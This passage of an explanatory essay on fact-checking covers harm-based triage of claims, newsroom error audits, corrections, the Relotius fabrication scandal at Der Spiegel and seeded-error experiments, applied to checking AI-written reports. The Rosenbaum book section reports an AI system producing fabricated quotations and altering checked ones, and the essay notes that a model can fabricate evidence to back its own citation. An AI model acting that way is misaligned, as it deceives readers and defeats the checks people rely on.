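The checker then asks whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm if they acted on it. The number needed varies widely. Many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring at a Washington restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. A consumer boycott needs thousands of people to hurt a large company. Without direct evidence of belief, the checker considers how plausible the claim is, how easy it is to understand, whether it repeats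 a familiar story, how it affects people emotionally, and how credible its source seems. In a few cases a claim can do harm without being believed, as when officials use a false number in a bureaucratic process without thinking about it.

Finally, the checker asks whether the people who believe the claim have the means and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing it repeatedly. If they have neither, the model predicts no specific harm, no matter how many people believe it.

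This is awkward to use for triage because answering the opening question requires the fact-check itself. A desk that followed the steps literally would finish the research before learning that the claim hardly mattered. To choose claims in advance, a checker has to ask how wrong a picture each one would give if it were false.

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from the 2024 trial that it can help focus limited resources on urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones says it still needs to be tested whether different people apply the criteria consistently and whether independent researchers find that the model's predictions match what happens. Until then, the model offers a careful way to reason about harm, but there is little evidence on how well it predicts harm.

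Full Fact and the University of Westminster have since applied it to AI fakes. These make up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its October comment article, *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact's underlying analysis, *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, covers 112 items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including fabricated video and audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots. The analysts judged that 94 gave a substantively false or misleading picture and 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They found a substantive potential for specific harm in 46, and little or none in the other 66.

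Under the model, a narrowly inaccurate claim can't have that potential, so the 46 must all be among the 94. About half of the items that seriously misled people therefore had little prospect of causing a specific injury. A desk that judged harm separately from falsehood could set those items aside, provided its judgements of harm were right. The proportion could easily differ among AI fakes in general, because the 112 are selected examples, not a random sample.

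### How far desks agree, and the charge of bias

Fact-checkers at the large American organisations believe they choose similar claims to check. In 2018, Kyra Haas spent a semester at PolitiFact and interviewed senior staff there, at FactCheck.org and at the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column. Eugene Kiely, FactCheck.org's director, told her it was sometimes "eerie" how often the three checked the same statement (Haas, *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*). All three also separately checked President Trump's tweet that poor forest management was the only reason for California's wildfires, and found it false and too simple.

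Kiely gave no figures, and a coincidence is easier to remember than the times the desks chose differently. Some overlap is also likely because all three desks follow the president closely and avoid ambiguous statements. Avoiding ambiguous statements probably makes their verdicts look more consistent too. Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor, told Haas that many claims have "a flavor of opinion" and can be very tricky to check. If desks skip the hardest of these, the claims they would disagree on most often never get two verdicts to compare.

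Fact-checkers in different countries agree on the criteria but rank them differently. Some of the people Sehat and colleagues interviewed thought a claim was more urgent if the public had little reliable information about its subject. Only those from places with a lot of false science and health claims ranked this criterion highly. Fact-checkers in places where political, religious and social conflict was the main concern considered it unimportant. Both groups may be right about their own audiences, but they would order the same list of claims differently.

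Critics have long accused fact-checkers of choosing claims to favour one political side. Desks answer that the supply of claims is itself uneven. Kiely pointed out that there had been more Republicans than Democrats in Congress, so Republicans made more statements to check. In 2010, he said, FactCheck.org probably wrote more about Democratic advertisements, because Democrats were making over-the-top claims while fighting to keep the House of Representatives. The organisation has closely checked the president's statements since it began, whichever party held the office. Full Fact considers whether its checks cover the whole political spectrum.

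These replies explain how a fair desk could publish uneven totals, but a biased desk could give the same replies. The totals alone can't be used to tell the two apart, because they don't show how many false claims each party made. FactCheck.org's archive is especially unsuitable for comparing parties, because the site doesn't publish checks of statements that prove true. A random audit of each party's statements, including the true ones, would be a fairer test.

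### Applying the criteria to one document

Suppose a town's transport officer has an AI-written report that recommends buying electric buses. The report includes claims that the batteries last twelve years, that the manufacturer was founded in 1994, and that electricity will stay cheaper than diesel for the next decade. Here, harm means the damage done by acting on a false claim. The founding date is like the type of plane in the crash report, because correcting it would not change how the officer sees the purchase. If the battery claim is wrong, the town could have to replace the batteries years early.

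Cunliffe-Jones's later questions are easier for the officer to answer than for a public fact-checker, who has to guess what thousands of strangers believe and might do. The officer knows what decision the report is for, who will make it and how much money is involved. The questions become harder if the report has no definite purpose, or if colleagues will later copy figures from it for decisions the officer can't foresee.

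Within a document, a claim's reach becomes how much of the rest depends on it. The cost per mile, the comparison with diesel and the recommendation may all depend on the twelve-year battery life. The officer should check that figure early, even if it appears only once, in the middle of a paragraph about maintenance.

Dependence is harder to see than online reach, because the officer has to trace the argument to find how many conclusions use a figure. Readers may instead go by something more visible, such as whether a claim appears in the summary or how often the report repeats it, much as the German and Austrian desks favoured what they could count. A list of claims won't include an assumption that the report never states, for instance that the buses will run on flat routes, even though the battery life may depend on it.

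Public fact-checkers may be right to leave an obscure falsehood alone, because checking it could give it more publicity. Checking a report privately doesn't carry that risk, and even an obscure claim in the report can be decisive.

Checkability still matters, and Cazzamatta's distinction is useful for someone with only two hours. The officer can look up the battery warranty in minutes. Checking whether the batteries really last twelve years in service might take more than an afternoon if the evidence is in other towns' maintenance records. The price forecast can't be checked yet. The recommendation may depend on it, so the officer can't drop it for another claim as a public fact-checker would, and will have to check the figures behind it or work out whether the buses would still be worth buying if it were wrong.

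The Indian fact-checkers' preferred order, which puts harm first, therefore suits a document better than starting with whatever is verifiable. A reader who follows it at least learns which important claims remain unchecked.

The criteria also do little to identify which claims are likely to be wrong. Public fact-checkers get some clues from knowing who made a claim and whether that person has spread rumours before, and they look out for loaded language. Readers also send in suspicious statements. According to Haas, PolitiFact estimated that about 30 percent of its checks began this way, and the *Washington Post* team put its share at about half. In an AI report, one system has written every sentence, usually in the same even tone, and no one has flagged anything. The officer can rank claims by harm to see where an error would do the most harm, but has to judge the chance of an error from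 evidence about the mistakes that models make.

Ranking claims one at a time can also miss damage that builds up across a report. The fact-checkers who worried about the Tyson photograph were thinking more of the story it belonged to than of the picture itself. The bus report might slightly overstate the fuel savings, the range, the resale value and the passengers' enthusiasm. The officer could reasonably rank each of these overstatements low, but together they could be the reason the town buys the buses.

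## Counts of errors before and after publication

A checker who ranks claims by harm still doesn't know how many of them are wrong, and desks seldom know how many errors they print. Researchers have been trying to count those errors since 1936, when Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor in Minnesota, clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies. He mailed each one to a person named in it and asked what was wrong. According to the journalist Jonathan Stray, who has collected the results of such audits, 591 items came back, and 46 percent contained at least one error. Most later audits have copied Charnley's method. It is cheap, and the people in a story know how to spell their names, what they said and when the meeting took place.

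### The American, Swiss and Italian audits

Scott Maier, a former reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon, ran the largest audit with his colleague Philip Meyer. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) describes the procedure. The researchers clipped every locally written, bylined story from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. For each story, they wrote to the first person it mentioned who had first-hand knowledge of the events. They mailed nothing until the batch was complete, because reporters who heard about the audit might have taken more care.

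Accounts of the sample differ. Maier himself writes of 22 newspapers in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, while other summaries give 14 newspapers and 4,800 stories. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) gives the clearest figures. The published study covered 14 newspapers, and the researchers sent out 4,800 stories and got 3,287 back, so the error rates are based on those 3,287. The figure of 22 newspapers seems to describe the whole two-year project.

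The people who replied found something wrong in 61 percent of the stories. Excluding matters of judgement, such as misplaced emphasis, they found errors in 48 percent, with a range of 42 to 57 percent across newspapers. The fieldwork was done in 2002 and 2003, according to AJR, a journalism magazine. Maier later noted that nobody had measured how newsroom job cuts since then had affected accuracy.

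In 2008 Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the audit with five regional newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy, sending out 1,000 stories in each country. Of the 504 returned in Switzerland, 60 percent had a factual error. Only 154 came back in Italy, so the team treats the Italian figure of 52 percent as exploratory. The comparable American figure is 48 percent. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, lists the Swiss 60 percent in the same column as an American figure of 61 percent, which makes the two countries look alike even though only the American figure includes complaints about judgement.

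The same kinds of error came up most often in both countries. The table gives the share of all returned stories in which somebody reported each kind.

| Kind of error | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Quotation distorted | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
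| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Wrong job title | 8.5% | 11.6% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Wrong date | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The most common complaint was missing information, which a claim-by-claim check can't catch. Date errors were among the rarest, so a reader who checks only dates will find few mistakes, even though dates are near the top of *Der Spiegel*'s list for checkers in a hurry. Most of the errors were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), the Americans rated factual errors 2.8 on average and the Swiss rated them 2.5.

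### When the complaint is wrong

These percentages assume that the person who complains is right. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, tested that assumption with reporters at two San Jose newspapers. People named in 270 stories had reported 246 errors. Tillinghast set aside the complaints about headlines, which reporters don't usually write, and asked 47 reporters about the remaining 200. The reporters rejected 78 percent of them. They accepted 46 percent of the complaints about plain facts but only 5 percent of those about judgement.

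Reporters have an interest in denying mistakes. Those with at least ten years in journalism accepted a third of the complaints, twice the share that less experienced reporters accepted, so some of the denials were probably defensive. But the people in the stories also have an interest in blaming someone else. When Maier's respondents explained the errors, they often blamed the reporter's poor understanding of the subject, and they blamed wrong information from a source in only about 1 percent of the stories.

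The dispute affects even the 48 percent figure, because Maier counted misquotations as factual errors, and they were the most common kind. Tillinghast had examined specific complaints about misquotation and moved them to the judgement group, where reporters rejected nearly every complaint. So part of the American factual error rate consists of disagreements about what somebody said, which nobody can settle without a recording.

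Respondents also overlook errors. A mayor can tell whether a story quotes her correctly but may not notice that it gets a neighbouring town's budget wrong. William Blankenburg also found that people were less critical of reporters they knew. The best evidence that respondents don't exaggerate wildly comes from Ireland, where, Porlezza and colleagues report, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves in 2009 and found errors in 29. The sample is small, but its 54 percent error rate is close to what the mailed surveys found.

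### Errors per story and errors per claim

Half of all newspaper stories reportedly contain an error, but the error rate for individual claims must be much lower, because one wrong claim is enough for a story to count as flawed. A follow-up study by Maier of ten newspapers from the wider project allows a rough estimate of that rate, because it counted errors as well as flawed stories. Slate reports that about 69 percent of the 3,600 people contacted replied, which is about 2,480 stories, and that they found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 of those stories.

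- Share of stories with an error: 1,220 ÷ 2,480 = 49 percent.
- Errors per story: 2,615 ÷ 2,480 = 1.05.

To get a rate per claim, we would have to divide the second figure by the number of claims in a story, which the study didn't count. The investment memos in the study by Luo and colleagues had roughly 50 claims per thousand words. At that density, a 600-word news story would have about 30 claims, although the person who received it might have been able to judge only ten of them. According to a broadcast from WNYC Studios, though, hundreds of facts go into a story.

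| Claims assumed per story | Errors per claim |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 30 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

The same surveys are therefore consistent with one claim in ten or one in two hundred being wrong. The middle row is the most reasonable guess, but it assumes a density taken from financial memos.

A longer document is more likely to contain an error, even if the writer is equally careful throughout. Suppose 3.5 percent of claims are wrong and the errors are independent of one another. A report with 200 claims would then contain seven errors on average and have less than one chance in a thousand of containing none. In Tillinghast's study of the San Jose papers, people found errors in 40 percent of stories shorter than ten column inches and 63 percent of those longer than twenty. Any comparison between newspapers and AI reports has to use rates per claim, because comparing "half of newspaper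 stories" with "nearly all long reports" would make the reports look much less accurate even if their claims were exactly as reliable.

Errors also cluster. About half the stories had none, and the rest averaged just over two each. If errors had fallen at random, an average of 1.05 per story would have left only about a third of the stories without any. Some of the clustering may come from fussy respondents, and a reporter who misunderstands one thing can get several claims wrong. Even so, someone who finds one error in a document has reason to expect others.

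### Why corrections can't measure accuracy

Newspapers corrected only 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, just under 2 percent, so counting published corrections, though much easier, would miss most of the flawed stories. None of the ten papers corrected more than 4.2 percent. One reason is that newspapers seldom heard about their mistakes. Only 130 people said they had told the paper. According to Maier's article in Nieman Reports, many of the others thought the error too small to bother with, doubted that a correction would help, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate.

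Only four of the 130 complaints, or 3 percent, led to corrections. Editors may have disagreed that some of the reported errors were mistakes, as Tillinghast's reporters did, though the study left out matters of judgement. Yet surveys have found that most American newspaper editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows when they detect an error.

The number of corrections also depends on how hard a publication looks for errors. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, after it began inviting readers to report mistakes by phone and email. When NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its accuracy can't have fallen that much in a month, so a long list of corrections may well be a sign of a more careful newsroom.

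Public fact-checkers show similar differences. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) covers all 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, whose code requires them to correct every known mistake except typing and grammatical errors. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 of the organisations published a total of 490 corrections, and 19 published none. Most published fewer than one correction per hundred fact-checks, and organisations that produced more fact-checks did not have noticeably higher or lower correction rates.

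The researchers then read a random sample of 299 corrections. More than half were small factual changes or updates that did not change the conclusion, and about a fifth fixed typing errors or style. Another 56, or 18.7 percent, changed the verdict or the method behind it. If the sample is typical, 62 organisations made about 90 such corrections in almost two years.

This could mean that European fact-checkers are very accurate or that they seldom admit mistakes. An organisation would publish one correction per hundred articles if it got one article in a hundred wrong and corrected every error, or if it got half its articles wrong and, like the American newspapers, corrected 2 percent of the flawed ones. Brautović and colleagues therefore say that their findings describe how open fact-checkers are about corrections, not how many errors they make.

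### Errors caught before printing

All these counts start with errors that readers could see. The best-known count of errors caught before publication comes from a 2008 thesis at the University of Hamburg, which tallied every correction *Der Spiegel*'s checkers made in one issue. Of the 1,153 corrections, about 300 concerned spelling and style. Janssen gives the rest as 449 mistakes and 400 imprecise passages, of which more than 85 percent, or over 700, counted as relevant or very relevant.

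The total of 1,153 corrections is roughly in line with netzwerk recherche's *Fact-Checking* (2010), a reader for a German journalism conference, which gives an average of about ten errors removed per page. At that rate, the corrections would cover about 115 pages, a plausible length for a thick weekly. But the average may come from the same thesis, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

This count can't be combined with the newspaper audits to work out what share of errors a checking desk removes. The errors caught before printing come from the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, and those found afterwards come mostly from American regional dailies. The magazine's specialists went through every line with an archive at hand, whereas the newspaper audits relied on one person's memory of part of a story. The thesis also counted imprecise wording that a respondent in the newspaper audits might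 never have mentioned. Above all, it counted only the errors the checkers caught. Measuring their miss rate, the share of errors they looked at and failed to notice, would require a second count of the same issue after it was printed.

The thesis does show that ordinary editing can miss many mistakes. *Der Spiegel*'s checkers receive a page after the editor has finished with it, so a professional writer and at least one editor had already missed the 449 mistakes. This supports having a separate checker, but without its checkers the magazine might print fewer than 449 additional mistakes per issue, because writers may be less careful when they know that somebody will check their work. Bertram Weiß, a journalist who helped organise the German conference, raised this possibility in netzwerk recherche's *Fact-Checking*, the volume of papers from the event. He also listed as open questions what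 happens to a publication's content when fact-checking stops, which errors checkers miss, and which ones they introduce.

No study yet appears to compare error rates with and without a checking desk. The closest evidence is the difference between Swiss and American newspapers. Porlezza attributes it mainly to the American habit of having separate editors go over reporters' work, while Swiss journalists are usually responsible for their own stories. His earlier paper with Maier and Russ-Mohl offered editing as only one possible explanation and warned against concluding that Swiss newspapers were less accurate at all. Swiss respondents may simply have been stricter, and Porlezza told Poynter, an American journalism institute, in 2012 that they seemed to report more minor errors. The comparison also concerns an extra round of editing, not the checking of each claim against its source.

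Maier writes in Nieman Reports that error rates "fall markedly" when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and newsrooms hold people accountable for mistakes, but he gives no figures for either practice.

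## Investigations of documents that passed review and were wrong

When a document fails very publicly, its publisher sometimes investigates how the errors got past review, which an error count can't show. The fullest account comes from *Der Spiegel*, whose checkers once made 1,153 corrections in a single issue. On 19 December 2018 the magazine announced that Claas Relotius, one of its most admired reporters, had invented people, scenes and interviews. A commission of three investigated the case from January 2019, and *Der Spiegel*'s *Der Fall Relotius* (2019) is its final report.

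Two of the commissioners worked for the magazine. The third, Brigitte Fehrle, was a freelance journalist and former newspaper editor. Relotius declined through his lawyer to speak to them, so the report relies on documents and on interviews with his colleagues. The report is strongly critical of the magazine, even though those colleagues had some reason to stress how clever he had been.

### One checker for every subject

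Relotius began writing for *Der Spiegel* as a freelancer in 2014 and joined the staff in April 2017. The magazine and its website published about 60 of his pieces, and he won roughly 40 prizes. Fehrle's *The shock*, an article from three years after the scandal, reports that rechecking found almost all the pieces to be incorrect or completely false.

By 2019 the documentation department had about 80 people, some 50 of whom verified articles, mostly on desks that matched their expertise. The exception was the Society section, which specialised in reportage (long narrative stories with scenes and characters) on any subject. The magazine had set up the section in 2001 with the staff of a failed sister title, including their checker. From then on, he and one half-time colleague verified the section's stories, including Relotius's, wherever they took place.

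The checker seldom asked the subject specialists for help. Colleagues had noticed his "white" manuscripts, on which he had corrected very little, which was most unusual at the magazine. Others said they couldn't tell what he had already settled with the editors, because he did so much of it by word of mouth. A manuscript with few corrections can mean that the copy was accurate, as with Neil Sheehan's book at *The New Yorker*, or that nobody checked it very closely.

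### Scenes, people and quotations

The magazine's rules allowed some of this. They set softer criteria for reportage, interviews and reviews than for news, and required only limited checking of how places and social settings looked. Checkers using an archive in Hamburg can confirm the date of a battle, but not what a prison cell in Iraq smelled like. The blog post *Advice for Der Spiegel*, by ayjay, quotes the magazine's explanation that the problem was in Relotius's on-the-ground reporting, which relied on the "fundamental trust" that editors place in every journalist.

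Clemens Höges, one of the commissioners, argued in the magazine that the department could verify a lot but would struggle to verify completely "what a man in the desert did one night." That is a fair defence in the desert case, but many of the people in Relotius's stories could be reached by phone. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019), a spokesman said the magazine's checking did not include contacting the subjects of articles. *The New Yorker*'s checkers try to call everyone in a story. Relotius claimed to have spoken by phone to the parents of Colin Kaepernick, the American football player, and Kaepernick's lawyer later denied it. A checker who had called the lawyer before publication would probably have heard the same denial.

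Relotius also steered checkers towards side issues. He would ask them to look again at one detail because he felt unsure of it, and say that another needed no research because he got it from the local police. At *The Atlantic*, Rolzhausen's most important question is what the author is most worried about. Relotius volunteered worries that directed checkers away from what he had invented.

When nobody could verify a passage, he said he had seen it himself or had read it in files on site. He told editors he had forgotten or mislaid notes and recordings, and he registered email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources, Columbia Journalism Review reports. In several cases he intervened in the online publication of a story or its translation into English, presumably to make its subjects less likely to read it.

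The desk also missed errors it could have caught from Hamburg. The recheck found glaring oversights by the Society section's checker, even allowing for the softer rules. The commission thought that noticing the many ordinary factual errors together might have led to a different view of Relotius's work. In January 2019 the department's managers similarly said that very careful checking could have pointed them towards his inventions, but only if they had already been sceptical of him.

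The difference between what checkers can and can't verify in an archive is therefore only part of the explanation. Maier's newspaper data suggest that errors cluster, so a wrong fact about a town is some evidence against the scenes set there. A checker who corrects the fact without looking harder at those scenes ignores that evidence.

### The reader's email and other warnings

On 11 November 2015, a reader who edited specialist magazines emailed the editor-in-chief's address about "Blindgänger" ("Dud"), a short Relotius piece about Kathryn Rawlins, from Atherstone in Warwickshire, who had kept a First World War shell at home for years as a vase. The reader had checked the piece with a simple Google search. The email listed its errors in detail, and the reader wrote that one of them made the whole story collapse.

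The secretaries forwarded the email the same day to Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, and Matthias Geyer, who ran the Society section. Nobody answered the reader or asked the documentation department to look into it. Brinkbäumer remembered the complaint roughly and said he had passed it on and had asked the section to reply. Geyer could not remember it.

The email concerned a real person, Rawlins. The shell had served as a vase, and Relotius had exchanged emails with her and spoken to her briefly by phone. He seems to have copied many of the other details from British newspapers, choosing the most dramatic, including the false claim that the shell was live when she called the police. The commission says that each of three clear warnings could have stopped him, at least in theory. This one might not have, because an editor who followed it up might have decided that he was careless and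 told him to be more careful. Still, an editor with that email had a good reason to check a second story.

A stronger warning came in April 2017, when a team from the magazine's television arm went to Iraq to interview a boy from "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"), Relotius's story about two brothers whom Islamic State had used as suicide bombers. They found him, but he had a different name, was in a different prison and apparently wasn't the other boy's brother. A senior colleague was sure he had mentioned this in passing to someone who ran the Society section, though the section's heads said they knew nothing about it. Relotius then appeared in the editing room and explained the discrepancies away. The film-makers didn't pursue them, partly because they assumed the documentation department had checked the story.

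In a similar case in July 2018, a reader who knew a good deal about the US death penalty sent Relotius an annotated copy of his story about a woman who travels to executions, and told him she suspected it was invented. He replied the next day, apparently grateful for her interest, and she dropped the matter. She later said she had believed him partly because he wrote for *Der Spiegel*.

In both cases, people had good evidence against a story but set that evidence aside because they respected a magazine known for its checking. Someone who receives an AI report and is told that a colleague has "been through it" can easily dismiss their own doubts in the same way, and should ask which sources the colleague opened.

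### How Juan Moreno proved it

Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, came across the fraud because the magazine made him share a story with Relotius. In November 2018 Moreno was reporting from Mexico on migrants heading for the US border, and Relotius was to supply scenes with an armed militia on the US side. The two never met and spoke only once by phone. According to Schuler in *Telling it like it is*, Moreno thinks this helped him, because nearly everyone at the magazine found Relotius charming.

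The photographs gave Moreno his first firm evidence. On 14 November he saw the layout of the story, whose main character was a militiaman called Chris Jaeger. *The New York Times* had identified the same man as Chris Maloof, and the picture dated from 2016. That night Moreno sent his evidence in confidence to the checker responsible. The checker rang him the next day and said his job was to verify the text in the normal way, and that beyond this he had to believe the author.

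Moreno phoned Geyer on 16 November and two days later sent a long email that included Maloof's Instagram profile. In the commission's view, the editors could have exposed Relotius from that moment by writing to Maloof to ask whether he knew Relotius or had ever called himself Jaeger, or by phoning the photographer. Instead they passed Moreno's email to Relotius and asked him for a written response, which gave him the chance to forge more evidence. A model asked to confirm its own citation can likewise fabricate more evidence.

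The editors then put off a meeting until December because Relotius was going on holiday. Meanwhile, the magazine printed a cover story on climate change that opened and closed with his account of Kiribati, a Pacific country he had never visited. Geyer's defence was that Moreno had accused Relotius over only one story, and that nobody yet suspected systematic fraud.

By then Moreno was in Arizona, collecting evidence at his own expense. He showed a portrait of Relotius to Tim Foley, who appears in the story as "Nailer", and Foley did not know him. Maloof didn't know him either, and held the backs of his hands up to the camera. They had none of the tattoos Relotius had described.

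Even the videos did not settle the matter, because Relotius produced an email from Foley's wife, which he had altered to suggest he had been there. To show that an email could be faked, Moreno had a friend create an account whose address differed by one digit from that of a supposed militiaman. The office then received a message from that account vouching for Relotius and boasting of three killings. On 13 December the magazine opened Relotius's work email and discovered the forgery, and he confessed that afternoon.

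Asking one named man one question would have settled the matter. The editors took almost four weeks to get that far because they were weighing Relotius's credibility against a colleague's, and Relotius had much more.

### What the commission proposed and what the magazine adopted

The commission recommended random in-depth checks. Every Wednesday an app would pick a page number, and the story planned for that page would get an "extended verification". The department would ask the story's author for notes, photographs and recordings, and for contact details of the people in the story, including any interpreter or driver. The commission reasoned that someone like Relotius would then know he would eventually be caught.

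As a rough estimate, if a feature fills four pages of a 120-page issue, the draw has a 1 in 30 chance of landing on it. A writer's chance of facing at least one extended check is 29 percent over ten such features and 82 percent over fifty. The draw would catch a fabricator slowly, but a writer who knows about it has to consider it before inventing the first scene. Checking randomly drawn claims in an AI report has no such deterrent effect, because the report is already written.

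The commission also wanted to pick one story a week at random to go unchecked, so that all authors would have to work as if nobody would catch their mistakes. Several checkers had complained about writers who relied on the department. One said there were "two, three people" who would have no chance in the job market without it. These complaints are consistent with the possibility Bertram Weiß raised that checking makes some writers careless, but they come from the people who had to correct those writers' mistakes.

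It is unclear whether the magazine adopted either random draw. It gave the Society section's stories to subject specialists as soon as the scandal broke. Fehrle reports that it later introduced stricter rules for research and documentation, and an ombudsman's office where the head of the legal department, a checker and the head of news follow up tips. She doesn't mention random checks. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019), the magazine had spot-checked or completely re-reported 49 of Relotius's articles by April 2019, but that was a single investigation of an author who had already confessed.

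Reporters could spend weeks on a long story, while the department sometimes had four hours to check it, so the commission also wanted less urgent pieces to reach the checkers on Monday or Tuesday. It wanted checkers to refuse any manuscript whose author had not marked the sources. Before the magazine hired a reporter, checkers were to examine several of the applicant's published articles, other than those the applicant had chosen to submit.

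### True scenes in a misleading order

Apart from Relotius, the commission found one author who had clearly fabricated material for the magazine. It also received many tips about stories that were wrong but not invented, and picked out a few as examples. Such errors are less spectacular than fabrications and in some ways harder to guard against.

One reporter went to the Amazon to look for a German who had supposedly lived in the jungle for decades as a tribal chief. He met the man in a shopping centre on arriving, before the search began. He left that meeting out of the article and ended with a second one, also in a shopping centre, which he presented as a chance encounter after an adventurous search. Both meetings took place, so a checker who confirmed the scenes one at a time would have found little to correct, even though the article was built around a search for someone the reporter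 had already found.

Another story opened with an execution in a Kabul stadium in 1999 and a football match in the same stadium in 2012, and emphasised the contrast. The match was actually in a neighbouring stadium, about 750 metres away. The author said everyone he dealt with in Kabul used one name for the whole site. A checker who is underlining names and dates could easily pass over the word "same", on which the contrast depended. A reader with contacts among Afghan journalists noticed the error after publication.

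A cover story on the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg said that the mother of a demonstrator killed in Genoa watched the smoke from the riots from her hotel room. She had already returned to Italy by then, and her room had faced an inner courtyard. The magazine blamed misleading statements she had made by phone, but reading the sentence back to her would have caught the error.

### Twenty-six quotations in a book about truth

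Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality, came out in May 2026. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that the book contained 26 faulty quotations after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, as he had disclosed in the acknowledgments.

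Few AI-assisted documents get that much review. Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations in the book, which has more than 400 of them. But the number of tracked changes is poor evidence of checking. Editors mostly make these changes to improve the writing, and quotations are the one kind of sentence they normally leave alone. A manuscript can therefore go through five rounds of editing without anyone opening the source of a quotation.

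Rosenbaum says the early AI mistakes were easy to catch. They were dead web addresses, false reference numbers for papers, and quotations with no source. "Some of the errors that read cleanly survived," he writes. He also says that the AI "fixed" some quotations while he and his editors were revising the text. If so, a correct quotation could have been altered after someone checked it, and the checker would have had no reason to look again. A second check after the corrections, as at *Der Spiegel*, would catch an altered quotation if the checker compared it with the source word for word.

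The book attributed to Kara Swisher, a well-known technology journalist, a quote comparing a language model to a mirror, "polished and articulate, but ultimately empty behind the surface." It sounds like something a columnist would write. When *The New York Times* asked her about it, she replied by text message that she "never said that," according to a passage reproduced in FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026).

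Benjamin Mullin, the *Times* reporter who broke the story, had emailed Rosenbaum about a single quotation, which the book credited to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Mullin asked whether there was a citation. Rosenbaum recalls that by the end of that afternoon, Mullin was convinced he had his evidence. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the paper had reviewed. Rosenbaum acknowledged "a handful" at the time, and the number later rose to 26.

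The two quotations called for different checks. A checker can't call an unnamed researcher, so the checker has to ask the author for a document or a recording. For the other quotation, a checker could have asked Swisher herself. Tracing all 400 citations at an average of five minutes each would have taken about 33 hours, which is a long time for a reader with a deadline but short compared with the 15 months Rosenbaum's book spent in editing.

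For the new edition, Rosenbaum corrected the Swisher quotation and confirmed it with her by text. In the same article, he describes asking ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and prints the answer, which he labels as ChatGPT's. Even with that label, the answer is generated text and not evidence of the company's position.

### Which errors are left after a check

Relotius forged documents to protect his lies. Mullin faced nothing like that, which is probably why he needed only an afternoon while Moreno needed weeks. A reader who suspects an AI citation is usually in Mullin's position, since they can check whether the cited page exists and contains the words attributed to it.

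The reviews went wrong in similar ways. Reviewers put a lot of their effort into the prose. Ullrich Fichtner, the editor who had brought Relotius to the magazine, admitted that an editor who receives such a story is pleased and judges its craftsmanship and drama, not whether it is all true. Reviewers also gave credit for past performance, which in Relotius's case included prizes. Most of the AI's mistakes had been easy to see, and after catching a number of those, Rosenbaum could reasonably have expected to catch the next one.

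Checking the easy facts also changes what kind of errors remain. Suppose a report starts with ten errors in details such as dates and job titles, and ten in claims that are harder to check, such as what somebody said in private. A hurried checker corrects nine of the first kind and one of the second. This halves the number of errors, which is worth doing, but nine of the ten that remain are in the claims that are harder to check. A reader who tests a few dates will find almost all of them correct, and may trust the harder claims for that reason.

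True details can also make an invention more convincing. Relotius spent 38 days in Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, then filled his article about the town with people who did not exist or whose jobs and illnesses he had made up. Proof of the trip would have reassured a checker, but it would not have been evidence that his descriptions of the people were true.

The residents could judge the article better than anyone at the magazine in Hamburg. In April 2017 one of them, Michele Anderson, asked on Twitter why the reporter had spent time there "if he was just going to write fiction." Nobody at the magazine noticed the tweet. She and Swisher could contradict what they read because it concerned them directly, and most false statements don't have readers like that.

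The errors that become public scandals are therefore an unrepresentative sample. A fabricated quotation or reference is easy for an outsider to expose, because one denial or one failed search is nearly enough, and it makes a good headline. It is harder to expose an AI report that overstates what a real study found, because the outsider has to read the study and may end up arguing about wording. Famous cases make fabrication look like a larger share of AI errors than it is. A reader who learned only from them would spend the two hours confirming that the sources exist, and might never read one closely enough to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

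## Experiments on how people miss errors: rarity, fatigue and time pressure

Scandals show which errors got past reviewers, but not how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows how many there were to find. To measure the rate, researchers plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a document, give it to experienced reviewers and count how many of the mistakes the reviewers report. The best-known experiments of this kind tested peer reviewers, the outside experts who judge a research paper before a journal accepts it.

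### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal was about to publish. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports back. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they commented on. No reviewer found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

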